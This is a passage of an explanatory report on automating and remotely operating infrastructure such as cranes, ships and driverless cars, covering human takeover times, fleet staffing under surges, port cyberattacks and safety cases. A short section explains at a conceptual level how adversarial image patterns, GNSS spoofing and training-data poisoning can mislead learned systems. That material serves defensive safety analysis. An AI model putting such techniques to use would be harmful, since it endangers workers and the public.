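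Watching for rare faults is hard. Experiments on attention have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large.

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast things go wrong. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough, and she thought nobody should build a process without one if the consequences of failure were unacceptable. People can help when they have several minutes to think. To stay in practice, they could control the process by hand for part of each shift or train in a simulator. Nobody can simulate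 an unknown fault, so she wanted this training to also teach general strategies. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs people to step in, may require the most spending on training.

### What airline pilots forget

Bainbridge expected both manual and mental skills to fade. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average. A second pilot followed their instructions but gave no advice.

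Most of the pilots could still control the aircraft well by hand, although only two said they even sometimes practised without the autopilot and the display that shows pilots how to steer. When flying without these aids on the way to the airport, they left the assigned course in 1 of 48 cases and strayed from the assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 7 of 48.

The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the flight. They had all learned to navigate without the flight computer, but none still practised it. Only one of the 16 navigated without a significant error. Seven were off by two nautical miles (3.7 kilometres) or more when judging where they had to break off the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

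The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings that normally identify instrument faults, then made instruments fail. When every airspeed indicator gave false readings, all 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong. Fifteen still followed the readings until a stall warning went off, and eight pilots set off the warning at least four times. The pilots managed the first of the four tasks, noticing a problem, but struggled to work out what it was.

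These results support Bainbridge on mental skills more than on manual ones. Pilots made more navigation errors if their thoughts wandered more often, which suggests that people may keep their skills better if they actively follow what the automation is doing. But the experiment does not prove that, and it did not include pilots who had flown with less automation. It also tested each pilot only once, so it cannot show how much skill anyone had lost.

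Casner and colleagues add that manual skills may last only if people learn them thoroughly first. A remote crane operator who has never worked in a cab may have few such skills to retain.

### How long does it take to regain control?

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments, nearly all in simulators, on how quickly drivers take over from an automated car. Take-over time was measured from a warning or a dangerous event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average across 520 sets of results was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual sets ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In the slowest case, drivers had a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds.

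Some drivers take much longer than the average of 2.72 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to take over when there was no emergency. The drivers had been reading a newspaper or watching the system. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At 100 km/h, a car travels about 76 metres in 2.72 seconds and 714 metres in 25.7 seconds.

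In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), Liang, Calvert and van Lint reviewed 100 articles and warned that a car designed around the average driver would give slower drivers too little time to take over. Very early warnings can also backfire, because drivers may treat them as false alarms. Takeover times in real cars can differ a lot from those in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds from one set of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers.

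All of these times end when the driver first does something, but a driver who brakes after two seconds may not yet understand the danger. The drivers were also sitting in the car, whereas a remote operator may first have to finish helping another vehicle, then connect to this one and find out where it is.

### Advising, supervising and controlling

Remote operators can do three different jobs, which place very different demands on the operator and the connection:

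| Job | Connection | Acceptable delay | What the operator must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising: the operator answers a question and the machine stays in control | A few images or a short video, and a reply | Seconds or even minutes, if the machine can wait safely | The situation the question is about |
| Supervising: the operator watches one or more machines and can step in | Constant status data and alarms, with video when needed | Less than the time left to prevent harm | Which machine needs attention, and what it should be doing |
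| Directly controlling: the operator steers or moves the machine | Constant video one way and commands the other | A fraction of a second at speed, longer if the machine moves slowly | Almost everything a driver on board would know |

If the video reaches a remote operator half a second late, a car moving at 50 km/h is already about 7 metres past the position the operator sees.

Waymo's remote staff mostly advise, answering questions from the car's software, as Cyprus Mail explains. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) draws on expert interviews to describe a typical handover. The car alerts an operator while bringing itself to a safe state, usually a standstill. The operator connects, works out what has happened and decides whether to advise the car or drive it. After handing control back, the operator watches for a while before disconnecting.

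A remote helper who steps in after the car has stopped is under much less time pressure than drivers in takeover experiments. But the car must be able to stop somewhere safe without help, and during the San Francisco blackout some of the stopped cars were hazards.

ABB's new system would turn quay crane drivers mainly into supervisors. MarineLink reports that terminals could introduce "quay crane pooling", in which operators are no longer each assigned to one crane. The announcement does not specify how many cranes one person could safely supervise. Suppose, for illustration, that four operators supervise ten cranes. They could easily handle a snagged container on one crane. But if a gust set all ten loads swinging and each crane needed its own operator to control it directly, six cranes would have to wait.

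Ships may need all three jobs on one voyage. Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, describe an automated ship entering a difficult harbour. An operator on shore monitors it, adjusts its route or speed if necessary, and may steer it directly to the berth. (Whether the operator or the ship's master is then legally responsible is a separate question.) They sort the possible sources of danger into four groups:

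- the data link, for example if it suffers interference and has no backup
- the displays and controls, for example if a screen fails
- the operator, who may misread data or lack practice with a joystick
- designs that work as specified but are not good enough, such as a display that does not clearly warn that its data are old

The last group is easy to overlook because nothing has broken. For example, if the operator's display is ten seconds behind, the operator could steer around another ship's old position instead of its current one.

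Neurohr and colleagues also compared 15 methods for analysing hazards and found that only four covered all of these groups or could be extended to do so. Methods for technical faults and methods for human error mostly developed separately, so the researchers suggest combining them if no single method is enough. They also propose a shared database of hazards, so that each new control centre does not have to start from nothing. They have not yet analysed a real centre, and their model contains only one control station and one ship, so it cannot show what happens when many ships need help at once.

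### Eight hundred cars and twenty people

A small team can support a large fleet as long as the machines rarely need help. A hypothetical company has 800 driverless vehicles on the road. Each sends a request for help once every 10 hours, and each request takes one person a minute to answer. That makes 80 requests and 80 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep about 1.3 people busy on average. To be safe, the company keeps 20 people on duty, 15 times as many as it needs on an ordinary day.

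Then the traffic lights go out, and each car asks a question after every 10 minutes of driving. The wait follows in three steps:

1. Twenty people who take one minute per question can answer 20 questions a minute.
2. At that rate, they need 800/20 = 40 minutes to answer every car once, so each car gets one answer every 40 minutes.
3. In those 40 minutes, the car drives for 10 and spends 1 getting its answer. It waits for the other 29.

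At any moment, 200 cars are driving, 20 are getting an answer and 580 are waiting. If the first questions are evenly spread, the queue reaches this length in ten minutes, because all 800 cars ask once in that time and the staff answer only 200. Calling in more people would probably take longer.

The company would need about 73 people (800/11) to avoid a queue. If the questions are also harder than usual and take two minutes each, the 20 staff would need 80 minutes to answer every car once, and the wait would rise to 68 minutes.

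Pooling staff works on ordinary days because the machines have unrelated problems at different times. A blackout or storm gives them all the same problem at once, so a staffing plan based on years of ordinary records can leave too few people to respond.

The same event may also cut communications. A power failure can shut down mobile phone masts or the control office, and then even 73 people cannot help. Each machine therefore needs an emergency procedure that it can follow without an answer from anyone when it loses its connection. If the machine cannot get out of the way by itself, someone nearby has to be able to move it.

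### Who should decide in an emergency?

Engineers can avoid some of this queue by choosing carefully which decisions need a person. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish four ways to combine people and AI in critical infrastructure:

| Oversight mode | What people do | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Nothing in routine operation, though engineers set limits and fallbacks in advance | Actions too fast for people, such as balancing a power grid within milliseconds |
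| Human on the loop | Supervise and override if necessary | Steady operation and maintenance planning |
| Human in the loop | Approve each important action before it happens | Decisions with serious consequences, such as how to restore service |
| Human in command | Set the goals, limits and rules | Crises and unexpected events |

One system can use several modes at once or switch between them. For transport, Sharma and Pursiainen recommend supervision in routine operation and human approval or command in emergencies. They argue that AI may fail when events go beyond what its designers modelled, and that people are better at interpreting context and making moral choices. They accept that stress and too much information make people's decisions worse.

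Requiring approval in an emergency, however, can overwhelm the people who give it. Waymo's cars were in effect using the third mode when they asked for confirmation at dark traffic signals, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Human command would suit a large fleet better, because one person could decide how every car in a blacked-out district should treat dark signals, instead of staff answering hundreds of separate requests. Waymo's new option to mark an area as blacked out is similar.

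That one decision would need great care, because a mistake would affect every car in the area. It also wouldn't settle unusual cases, such as a junction where a police officer is directing traffic. Sharma and Pursiainen offer the four modes as a framework and do not test whether any of them improves results.

### Drills, reserves and fewer questions

Supporters of remote operation can reply that Bainbridge's problem is easier to solve in a control centre than in a cab, because a fleet's rare cases all reach the same team. Suppose a serious emergency happens once every 20,000 hours of driving (again, an invented rate). A driver who works 2,000 hours a year would face one about every ten years. If 800 vehicles each drove 10 hours a day, the fleet would have one every two and a half days. If a team of 20 people shared these cases equally, each person would handle one about every 50 days. Bainbridge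 noted that frequent alarms give operators useful experience.

A centre can also run drills without taking vehicles off the road, and it can keep staff in reserve. In the blackout example, the company would need 53 more people, who could do other work until a surge began. Ideally they would be based in another city, where the same power cut would be less likely to reach them.

Letting the machines answer routine questions can reduce the load further. If the cars in the blackout example could answer nine out of ten questions themselves, each would need help only after 100 minutes of driving, and about 8 of the 20 staff would be busy. But the remaining questions would probably be the hard ones. If each took five minutes instead of one, the company would need about 38 people. The staff would also lose practice on the easy questions, as Bainbridge described.

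Each part of this reply has some evidence behind it, but the whole arrangement has little. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers' second takeover was 1.00 second faster than their first. This suggests practice helps, but both takeovers were part of the same experiment, so the finding is little evidence that a drill held months earlier would help. In Casner's experiment, pilots whose airlines had them practise with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others when instruments failed, perhaps because their training covered only a few familiar faults. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend Bainbridge's idea to training, procedures and design, which can also worsen the problems they are meant to solve.

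Neurohr and colleagues cite a standard that lists the skills a remote operator of ships should have, and a European study that is developing basic and advanced courses. These are sensible preparations, but they do not show how well operators perform after training when several ships need help at the same time.

Waymo's cars crossed 7,000 dark signals in San Francisco, which is the best real-world evidence that machines can take over routine questions. Waymo says its cars only occasionally asked for confirmation, but the total does not show how many crossings needed an answer from a person. The company's update will not be properly tested until there is another outage of similar size.

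Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. According to Cyprus Mail, she and Koopman said that companies should need further permits once their fleets exceed a certain size. An unannounced drill would be one way to decide whether to grant such a permit. While the cars stayed parked, the company could send its staff questions recorded from a whole fleet, as fast as they would arrive in a blackout, disconnect part of the network, and measure the longest wait and the number of wrong answers.

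## Does efficiency make automated infrastructure easier to attack?

Attackers can cause situations that almost never arise by chance. Remote staff can practise for a repeat of the San Francisco blackout, which was an accident, but an attacker trying to overload them could cut the control centre's connection on the busiest evening of the year. The connections that let a few people run many machines from far away may also let an attacker in.

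### An attacker changes the odds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a port has two serious crane emergencies a year. A monitor misses one in 100 of them, and a backup brake fails in one in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, both happen in one emergency in 100,000, or about once in 50,000 years. Now suppose an intruder in the crane's network could start an emergency and disable both safeguards. If someone tries this in one year out of 100 and half of the attempts succeed, the port can expect an emergency with both safeguards disabled about once in 200 years, which is 250 times as often. A more durable brake would make the accidental double failure rarer, but it would not reduce the risk from an intruder.

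The failure-rate estimates described earlier assume that nobody causes emergencies deliberately. Testers search a simulator for failures much as an attacker would, but they then weight each failure by how often its conditions occur. If a certain pattern of glare blinds a crane's camera once in a million lifts, it adds almost nothing to the estimate. But an attacker who can reproduce the glare can cause the failure every time, on every crane that runs the same software.

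Attackers can also wait for the right moment. Sudarshan Daga, who surveys ships and ports for the Indian classification society IRClass, warns in *Ports Can No Longer Treat Disruption as an Exception* (2026) that severe weather during a cyber incident can defeat ordinary emergency plans. The two would rarely coincide by chance, but an intruder who is already in the network can use the weather forecast to time an attack for a storm.

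Nobody can predict with much confidence how often automated infrastructure will be attacked. In September 2025, MSCIO's *ATALANTA WEEKLY REPORT 05 SEP 11 SEP*, from an EU centre that warns ships about security threats, told ships' masters "not to trust in the recent low statistics" on satellite interference, because a single loss of signal in a small area can be dangerous. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency published with other US agencies and partners from six other countries, predicts that AI-enabled attacks will increase. A record of no attacks is therefore a poor basis for estimating a port's risk next year.

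### Misleading a machine without breaking it

In some attacks, every component works as its designers intended. The machine fails because it acts on false information.

Training changes a camera model's parameters to lower its error. Without changing the parameters, an attacker can search for small changes to the image that raise the error. The result might be a printed pattern that looks like decoration to a person but stops the model from detecting someone standing beside it. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Dirt and rain hardly ever form the right pattern, so a model can pass thousands of tests with dirty lenses and still have this weakness. As with smoke, the model's confidence may stay high. Engineers can train the model on known patterns, but an attacker can then look for new ones.

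Ships and driverless trucks often get their position from satellites, whose signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground. Jamming drowns out the signals, and the receiver usually shows that it has lost its position. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals, so the receiver calculates a wrong position and may raise no alarm. A loose cable led the crew of the *Royal Majesty* to follow wrong positions for about 34 hours, and spoofing can mislead a crew in the same way even when every cable is connected.

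In data poisoning, someone corrupts the records that a model learns from. Suppose an intruder relabels some training images so that people wearing one unusual kind of vest are marked as empty ground. The model could learn this exception and still do well on every test that doesn't include the vest. If a supplier pools data from many terminals, one corrupted batch could affect every terminal. CISA notes that poisoning can also be accidental.

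Power grids have a partial defence against false sensor readings, because the readings have to be consistent with each other. In a hypothetical example, one line brings 100 megawatts into a substation and two others carry away 60 and 40. If an intruder changes the 60 reading to 50, the numbers no longer add up, and the grid's software can flag the error. If the intruder also changes the 40 reading to 50, the readings pass the check. Operators or a learned controller might then send more power down a line that is already close to its limit.

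To falsify several readings consistently, an attacker has to know how the grid's parts are connected. CISA therefore wants owners to prioritize protecting network diagrams, schematics and similar documents, which stay useful to attackers for years. Developers may want copies of the same documents to build a simulator or train a model, and those copies would need protection too.

### Two port operators that had to stop

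The best-documented port attack hit Nagoya in Japan. One computer system manages the movement of containers at all five of the port's container terminals. It connects to their handling equipment and gates, as MLIT's *コンテナターミナルにおける情報セキュリティ対策等検討委員会の設置と進捗* (2023), a progress report from Japan's transport ministry, explains. In July 2023, the system stopped because of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's data so that the attackers can demand money to restore it. The ministry's final report, MLIT's *コンテナターミナルにおける情報セキュリティ対策等検討委員会 取りまとめ*, gives this timeline:

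| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 July, about 6:30 | Staff find that the system has stopped |
| About 7:30 | The system's own printer prints a ransom note |
| About 10:30 | Managers decide to put recovery first |
| About 14:00 | Staff discover that all the servers are encrypted |
| 5 July, about 12:00 | Staff finish restoring 45 virtual servers and start checking them for malware |
| About 21:00 | The check finds malware in the restored servers |
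| 6 July, about 7:15 | Staff finish removing it, but two of the main programs cannot exchange data |
| About 14:15 | The programs work together again, and staff start comparing the records with the containers in the yard |
| 15:00 to 18:15 | The terminals reopen one after another |

The terminals could not move containers through their gates for about two and a half days. The attack affected about 20,000 containers and delayed 37 ships, some by about 24 hours. Four Toyota sites reportedly stopped work.

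Ships could still load and unload because staff worked from printed lists, and no ship is known to have skipped the port. Staff could do this only because some of them remembered how to do the work from before the system existed. MLIT also relays a warning that preparing to do everything by hand would be unrealistic.

The attackers probably came in through a remote connection used for maintenance. The port had left it open to any internet address so that engineers could respond immediately in an emergency, and anyone with the right username and password could log in. The port had also failed to fix security flaws that had been public for months. The ministry's committee thought the attackers were more likely to have used a stolen or guessed password than the unfixed flaw in the remote connection, because it knew of no case in which this ransomware had used that flaw. It could not be sure,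 because the ransomware had encrypted the logs.

Some savings made recovery harder. The port kept backups for only three days, and some of them contained malware. To save storage and money, it had not backed up its development and test systems, which made the recovery slower and more expensive. It had an emergency plan for natural disasters but none for a failure of the system.

Four months later, an Australian port operator's response to an intrusion stopped work at its terminals. DP World Australia, which handles about 40% of the country's freight, found an intruder in its systems on 10 November 2023 and disconnected from the internet. According to a company statement in SBS's *Ports across Australia impacted as major operator tackles cybersecurity breach* (2023), this ended the intruder's access but also disrupted key systems that the terminals needed. The company also restricted access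 to the ports from the land side.

Jose (2023), in *DP World Australia Back Online After Cyber Incident*, reports that the company suspended operations for three days at its terminals in Melbourne, Sydney, Brisbane and Fremantle. It reopened them on Monday morning and expected to move about 5,000 containers that day. SBS's *DP World* puts the number of delayed containers at 30,000. Disconnecting from the internet may well have prevented something worse, but a terminal that could keep working offline could have shut the intruder out with much less disruption.

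Both attacks mainly caused delay. A container yard is usually safe when stopped, provided that no load is hanging from a crane, but stopping a power grid is itself harmful.

### Attacks on safety

On 10 May 2025, the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. The ship-tracking company Pole Star Global concluded that fake signals had given the crew a wrong position (Schuler, 2025, *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*). Schuler's article calls this jamming, but sending fake signals is spoofing.

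Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* reports that the ship's owner has not publicly confirmed the cause, although several independent analyses point to deliberate interference. The shipping association BIMCO says only that a ship "allegedly" ran aground after spoofing. Position data can show interference, but not what the bridge officers were looking at or whether they compared the satellite position with the radar. Lloyd's List found clean tracking data showing the ship leaving Jeddah on 19 June, 40 days after the grounding.

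Near a shoal, a position error of a few hundred metres is more dangerous than a much larger one, because large errors are easier to notice. Inside GNSS cites a report of ships in the region whose positions jumped by as much as 6,300 kilometres, which no officer would believe. MSCIO's *ATALANTA WEEKLY REPORT 16 MAY 22 MAY 25* (2025) advised ships in affected areas to consider traditional navigation without electronics. A ship with no crew could not do that. Its remote operator might see the same false position on the screen, and so might the operators of every other ship within range of the transmitter.

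In the 2017 Triton attack, intruders put malicious software on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers shut the plant down when, for example, the pressure gets too high. Plants keep them separate from the ordinary controls so that they still work when the ordinary controls fail. The malicious software caused a fault, and the controllers shut the plant down. The known damage was lost production. A physical key on the controllers can block reprogramming, but someone had left it in the position that allows changes. Leaving it there saves engineers from walking to the cabinet before every change.

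The Nagoya incident delayed more goods, but Triton is more worrying for rare emergencies. If the intruders' software had worked, the plant could have kept running normally with no protection. Nobody might have noticed until the pressure rose, because a safeguard that has not acted for years looks the same whether or not it works. The intruders could also have raised the pressure themselves.

These accounts give no sign that a learned system failed. The incidents are relevant because remote connections and shared systems helped make them possible. Learned systems tend to add to both, since their suppliers need data from the site and want to send back new versions. CISA notes that some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work.

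### What efficiency buys and exposes

Most of these weak points exist because they save time or money:

| Arrangement | What it buys | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | A specialist can fix a fault without travelling | Anyone with a stolen password may get in |
| Shared suppliers | An improvement made for one terminal reaches the others | A flaw or a corrupted update reaches them too |
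| Central scheduling | One program can plan the work of a whole port | One failure can stop the whole port |
| Fewer staff | Lower wages, and fewer people near moving machines | Too few people to take over or notice something odd |
| Less slack | Fewer idle cranes and less empty storage space | A short stop creates a long backlog |

Several terminals can be disrupted at the same time. In 2017, a cyberattack hit 17 terminals belonging to the shipping company Maersk, according to MLIT. The terminals were too far apart for a single storm to reach them all at once.

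Efficiency can also make it impossible to return to manual work, because computers let a terminal take on more work than people could do without them. MLIT compares two kinds of port system. Port authorities' system for processing arriving ships handles few enough cases for people to take over with paper forms. A terminal's operating system tracks every container, and at some terminals people could not do this by hand.

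This exposure to attack is worth accepting only if the efficiency gains are real, and terminal operators have to measure those for themselves. Automation could, for example, lower the wage bill without moving more containers per hour, and a faster crane is little use if the trucks can't keep up.

Even a real efficiency gain may not justify the risk once we count everyone who bears it. In a hypothetical example, central scheduling saves a port's terminals 4 million dollars a year, and an attack that stops them for three days costs them 6 million. The scheduling pays for itself unless such attacks happen more than once every 18 months on average. But each attack also costs factories, shops and truck companies another 34 million dollars. With those losses included, the scheduling is worthwhile only if attacks happen less than once every ten years. If they happened every five years, the terminals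 would still save money overall, but the total losses would be twice the savings.

Governments have a reason to step in when a company does not bear most of the harm. The Japanese Cabinet Secretariat's *名古屋港コンテナターミナルのシステム障害を受けた対応* reports that the Nagoya committee concluded in January 2024 that the state should review the security of terminal operating systems when it examines port companies' business plans. The committee also wanted ports added to the country's list of critical infrastructure.

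Europe's terminal operators see less of a conflict. In the foreword to Port Technology International's *Ports Under Pressure* (2026), the editor summarises an argument by Lamia Kerdjoudj, the head of their association FEPORT, that competitiveness and resilience reinforce each other. This is partly right, because a profitable terminal can afford better security, and digital records can be copied so that they survive a fire that would destroy paper ones. MLIT similarly warns ports not to give up on computers out of excessive fear. But a profitable terminal may not spend the money on security. Nagoya relied on the basic antivirus software that came with its operating system, although better software would have cost little compared with a two-day stop.

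### Defences and their price

Terminals can separate their operational technology, the computers and networks that control physical equipment, from their office systems and the internet. CISA recommends that equipment push data out to an AI system without giving that system a permanent way in. An intruder who takes over the AI system then has no ready-made path to the cranes.

This works well for a learned system that only gives advice. A model that predicts when a motor will wear out, for example, needs data from the motor but doesn't have to send anything back. A system that controls the crane has to send commands, so the terminal must either run it inside the protected network or open a path through the barrier. Running it inside makes it harder for the supplier to fix faults and update the system. CISA suggests asking suppliers whether their products can work without a constant internet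 connection, and whether the operator can switch off the AI features.

Operators also have to maintain separation during everyday work. The Nagoya connection existed for a good reason, because an engineer who can log in immediately may end an outage sooner. MLIT recommends allowing only known internet addresses and requiring a second proof of identity, such as a card. These restrictions cause little trouble on most days, but they cause the most in an emergency, when the engineer with the card may be travelling and unable to log in quickly.

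An independent safety system can protect people even when an intruder controls everything else. For example, a limit switch that directly cuts power to a trolley's motor does not depend on the learned controller's commands. MLIT tells terminals to check whether an intruder in the operating system could take control of connected equipment. This check is needed before anyone relies on such a switch. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology because they can be unreliable and invent information. An attacker's ability to feed them misleading text is another reason not to use them this way.

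Synergistic Simplex reduces unnecessary braking by letting its safeguard use lane information from the learned system, but an intruder in that system could use the same link to mislead the safeguard. A terminal operator who expects attacks might therefore prefer a simpler safeguard that is independent of the learned system, even if it causes more false stops.

Using different kinds of sensor makes a machine harder to mislead. Radar can reveal satellite spoofing because it does not depend on satellite signals, while a second satellite receiver adds little protection because it receives the same false signals. But someone has to decide how far the radar and satellite positions must differ to trigger an alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that radar errors are normally distributed with a standard error of 50 metres, and satellite positions are nearly exact. An alarm set at 150 metres would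 give a false alarm in about one comparison out of 370. An attacker could still shift the ship's apparent position by 100 metres, which is harmless in the open sea but could put a ship aground in a narrow channel. An alarm set at 60 metres would usually catch that shift, but would give a false alarm in almost one comparison out of four.

On land, CISA suggests training staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, including temperature or vibration sensors and what they can see and hear. This protects only sites that still have staff near the machine.

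The last defence is to keep people able to do the work by hand. CISA recommends that any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual operation, and it warns that staff may lose the skills they need for this. Nagoya had people who remembered the old way, but they will retire. Regular practice is the obvious way to replace their experience, but it is hard to justify by the number of containers it saves. In another invented example, a terminal moves 2,000 containers a day with its computers and 400 without them. If staff practise for half a day every three months, the terminal moves 3,200 fewer containers a year, or 32,000 fewer in ten years. If an attack shuts down the computers for three days once in those ten years, working by hand lets the terminal move only 1,200 containers that would otherwise have waited.

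The practice makes more sense with a narrower purpose. In an attack, the terminal needs people who can lower the loads hanging from its cranes, find a container of medicine and get it through the gate. DP World tried to retrieve sensitive freight first while its terminals were closed. A team can practise all of this with one crane on a quiet morning, at a fraction of the cost. The team should also practise for a computer failure, since MLIT found that many terminals had plans for natural disasters but hardly any had one for a system failure.

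CISA's guidance is sensible but voluntary. It does not measure how much each step reduces the risk or explain what to do when its recommendations conflict. For example, it recommends limiting how much AI controls equipment without a person in the loop, but an attack can flood that person with requests, as the blackout did to Waymo's staff. It also recommends updating AI models regularly, although every update needs new safety tests.

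### Patch now or test first?

Security specialists want to install a fix as soon as they learn of a flaw, before attackers can use it. Safety engineers want to test the changed system first, because the fix may introduce a new fault. If the safety tests take 12 weeks, somebody has to decide what to do with the system until they are finished.

Let w be the chance of a successful attack in any one week. The chance of at least one in 12 weeks is:

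1 − (1 − w)¹²

Suppose w is 1% for a computer that attackers can reach from the internet and 0.1% for one on a separate network. An attack costs 5 million dollars if it hits the scheduling server and 20 million if it hits a crane controller. An untested fix has a 5% chance of crashing the server, which costs 200,000 dollars, and a 2% chance of causing a 20-million-dollar crane accident. All of these numbers are invented. The average costs are:

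| System | Waiting 12 weeks for tests | Installing the fix at once |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling server, reachable from the internet | $570,000 | $10,000 |
| Crane controller on a separate network | $240,000 | $400,000 |
| Crane controller, reachable from the internet | $2.3 million | $400,000 |

The terminal should fix the scheduling server immediately, but it should test the fix for the crane controller before installing it, because that controller is on a separate network. If attackers can reach the crane controller from the internet, even a risky fix is better than waiting. Separating networks therefore helps keep intruders out and also gives safety engineers time to finish their tests. Nagoya had publicly known flaws and an open connection at the same time, although a fix would not have stopped someone with a stolen password.

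Learned systems make it harder to fix a security flaw quickly and still test the fix thoroughly. If someone finds a pattern that stops a crane's camera model from detecting people, there may be no faulty line of code to correct. The engineers would have to retrain the model and repeat all their earlier tests, and attackers could use the pattern in the meantime.

The terminal could do without the model for a while, which would avoid a choice between an unsafe old model and an untested new one. CISA recommends setting thresholds in advance for falling back to systems without AI. On the quay, workers could wear tags that stop the crane when they come too close, and a driver could return to the cab. The crane would move fewer containers for 12 weeks. It could not run this way if the terminal had removed the cab controls or no longer employed anyone who could use them.

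## What must be shown before such a system may operate?

Before a terminal uses a learned camera model to find people under its cranes, someone, such as a regulator, an insurer or the terminal's own managers, must decide that the cranes will be safe enough. They cannot wait for the model to handle hundreds of fires and power failures, so they must judge it on other evidence, such as tests, calculations and drills. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by such evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

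European regulators used to check mainly whether a company had followed detailed safety rules. Kelly (2003) describes a shift towards making developers and operators argue that their own systems are safe. This helps with new technology, because regulators don't have to write a rule for every design in advance. It also means that the company seeking approval writes the argument for it.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the brake can hold a full container". The evidence could be the record of a test with a heavier load. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim, for example that the crane's brake is the same type as the one tested and that staff regularly check it for wear.

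### A safety case for a crane

Suppose that at one terminal, a person steps under the load of each crane 20 times a year (all the numbers in this example are invented). A learned camera model watches the quay, and a programmed controller stops the load if the model finds someone underneath. Workers also wear radio tags that stop the crane when they come too close. A remote operator supervises three such cranes. The terminal wants to support this top claim for each crane:

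*Within its operating domain, the crane will move a load over an undetected person no more than once in 50 years.*

The operating domain covers winds up to 15 metres per second, visibility of at least 100 metres, clean and working cameras, and a quay where everyone wears a tag. The camera model misses one person in 100 and the tag system misses one in 10. If they miss people independently, the number of undetected people under each crane per year is:

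20 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.02

That is one person every 50 years, so each crane just meets its target. To rely on this calculation, the terminal has to support several narrower claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Weak point in a rare emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain: the crane accepts no new lifts in unsuitable conditions | Tests of the wind gauge, visibility sensor and camera checks | Wind or smoke may arrive in mid-lift |
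| Hazards: the engineers have found the important ones | Hazard analysis, incident reports and interviews with crane drivers | Two systems may have a hidden connection, as in the 2013 crane incident |
| Data: the images represent the people on this quay | Counts by weather, clothing and posture, with a second check of the labels | Few or no images show people running, lying injured or standing in smoke |
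| Model: it misses at most one person in 100 | Results on separate test images, reported for each condition | There are too few examples to support a figure for smoke |
| Monitor: it brings the crane to a safe state if the model becomes unreliable | Braking calculations, tests with deliberate faults and the measured false-alarm rate | One power failure may disable both the cameras and the monitor |
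| Staff: the operator responds to an alarm within 20 seconds | Unannounced drills | A storm may set off alarms on all three cranes |
| Security: an intruder cannot disable both the cameras and the tags | Separate networks and attempted break-ins by hired testers | An attacker may wait for a storm or use an unknown flaw |

The calculation also depends on the two safeguards failing independently, which they would not do in a fire. Smoke could hide firefighters from the cameras, and firefighters from outside the port would have no tags. Suppose a fire breaks out near each crane once in 20 years, and each time two firefighters walk under its moving load. Fires alone would put an average of about one undetected person under each crane's load every ten years, five times the rate the target allows.

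The terminal also needs an emergency procedure for leaving the operating domain when there is a fire. For example, the crane could set down its load and cut the power to its motors before the fire crew enters. Treating a fire as outside the domain, because visibility is poor and not everyone wears a tag, would keep the top claim true but would not protect the firefighters. The procedure would need its own evidence, including a test of whether the crane can still lower a container if the fire cuts the main power supply.

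Some claims remain strong even in emergencies that nobody has recorded. Lee and colleagues describe capability-limited claims, in which a system is safe because it cannot do certain things. For instance, if the camera model has no connection to the brake release, it cannot release the brakes in smoke, in a storm or after a bad software update. An inspector can confirm that the connection is absent by checking the wiring and the control software, without any data on fires. The terminal would be wise to rest as much of its case as possible on such claims, but they cannot cover every risk. A model that cannot release the brakes can still fail to notice a person.

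### Finding hazards without waiting for accidents

Engineers look for hazards in several ways. In a failure mode and effects analysis, they go through the components one by one and ask how each could fail and what would happen next. In a fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Both methods work best for accidents that start with something breaking.

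Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed with colleagues, also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. It treats safety as a problem of control and has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with all the commands and the feedback. For the crane, this would include the remote operator, the camera model, the programmed controller, the motors and the brakes.
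3. For each command, work out when it would be unsafe.
4. Find out what could lead to each unsafe command, such as an old image on a screen or a missing procedure.

In the third step, analysts consider four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the command "lower the load", they might find these:

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | A fire is spreading, and the load stays in the air |
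| Someone gives it in the wrong situation | A person is under the load |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The crane starts lowering before the load has stopped swinging |
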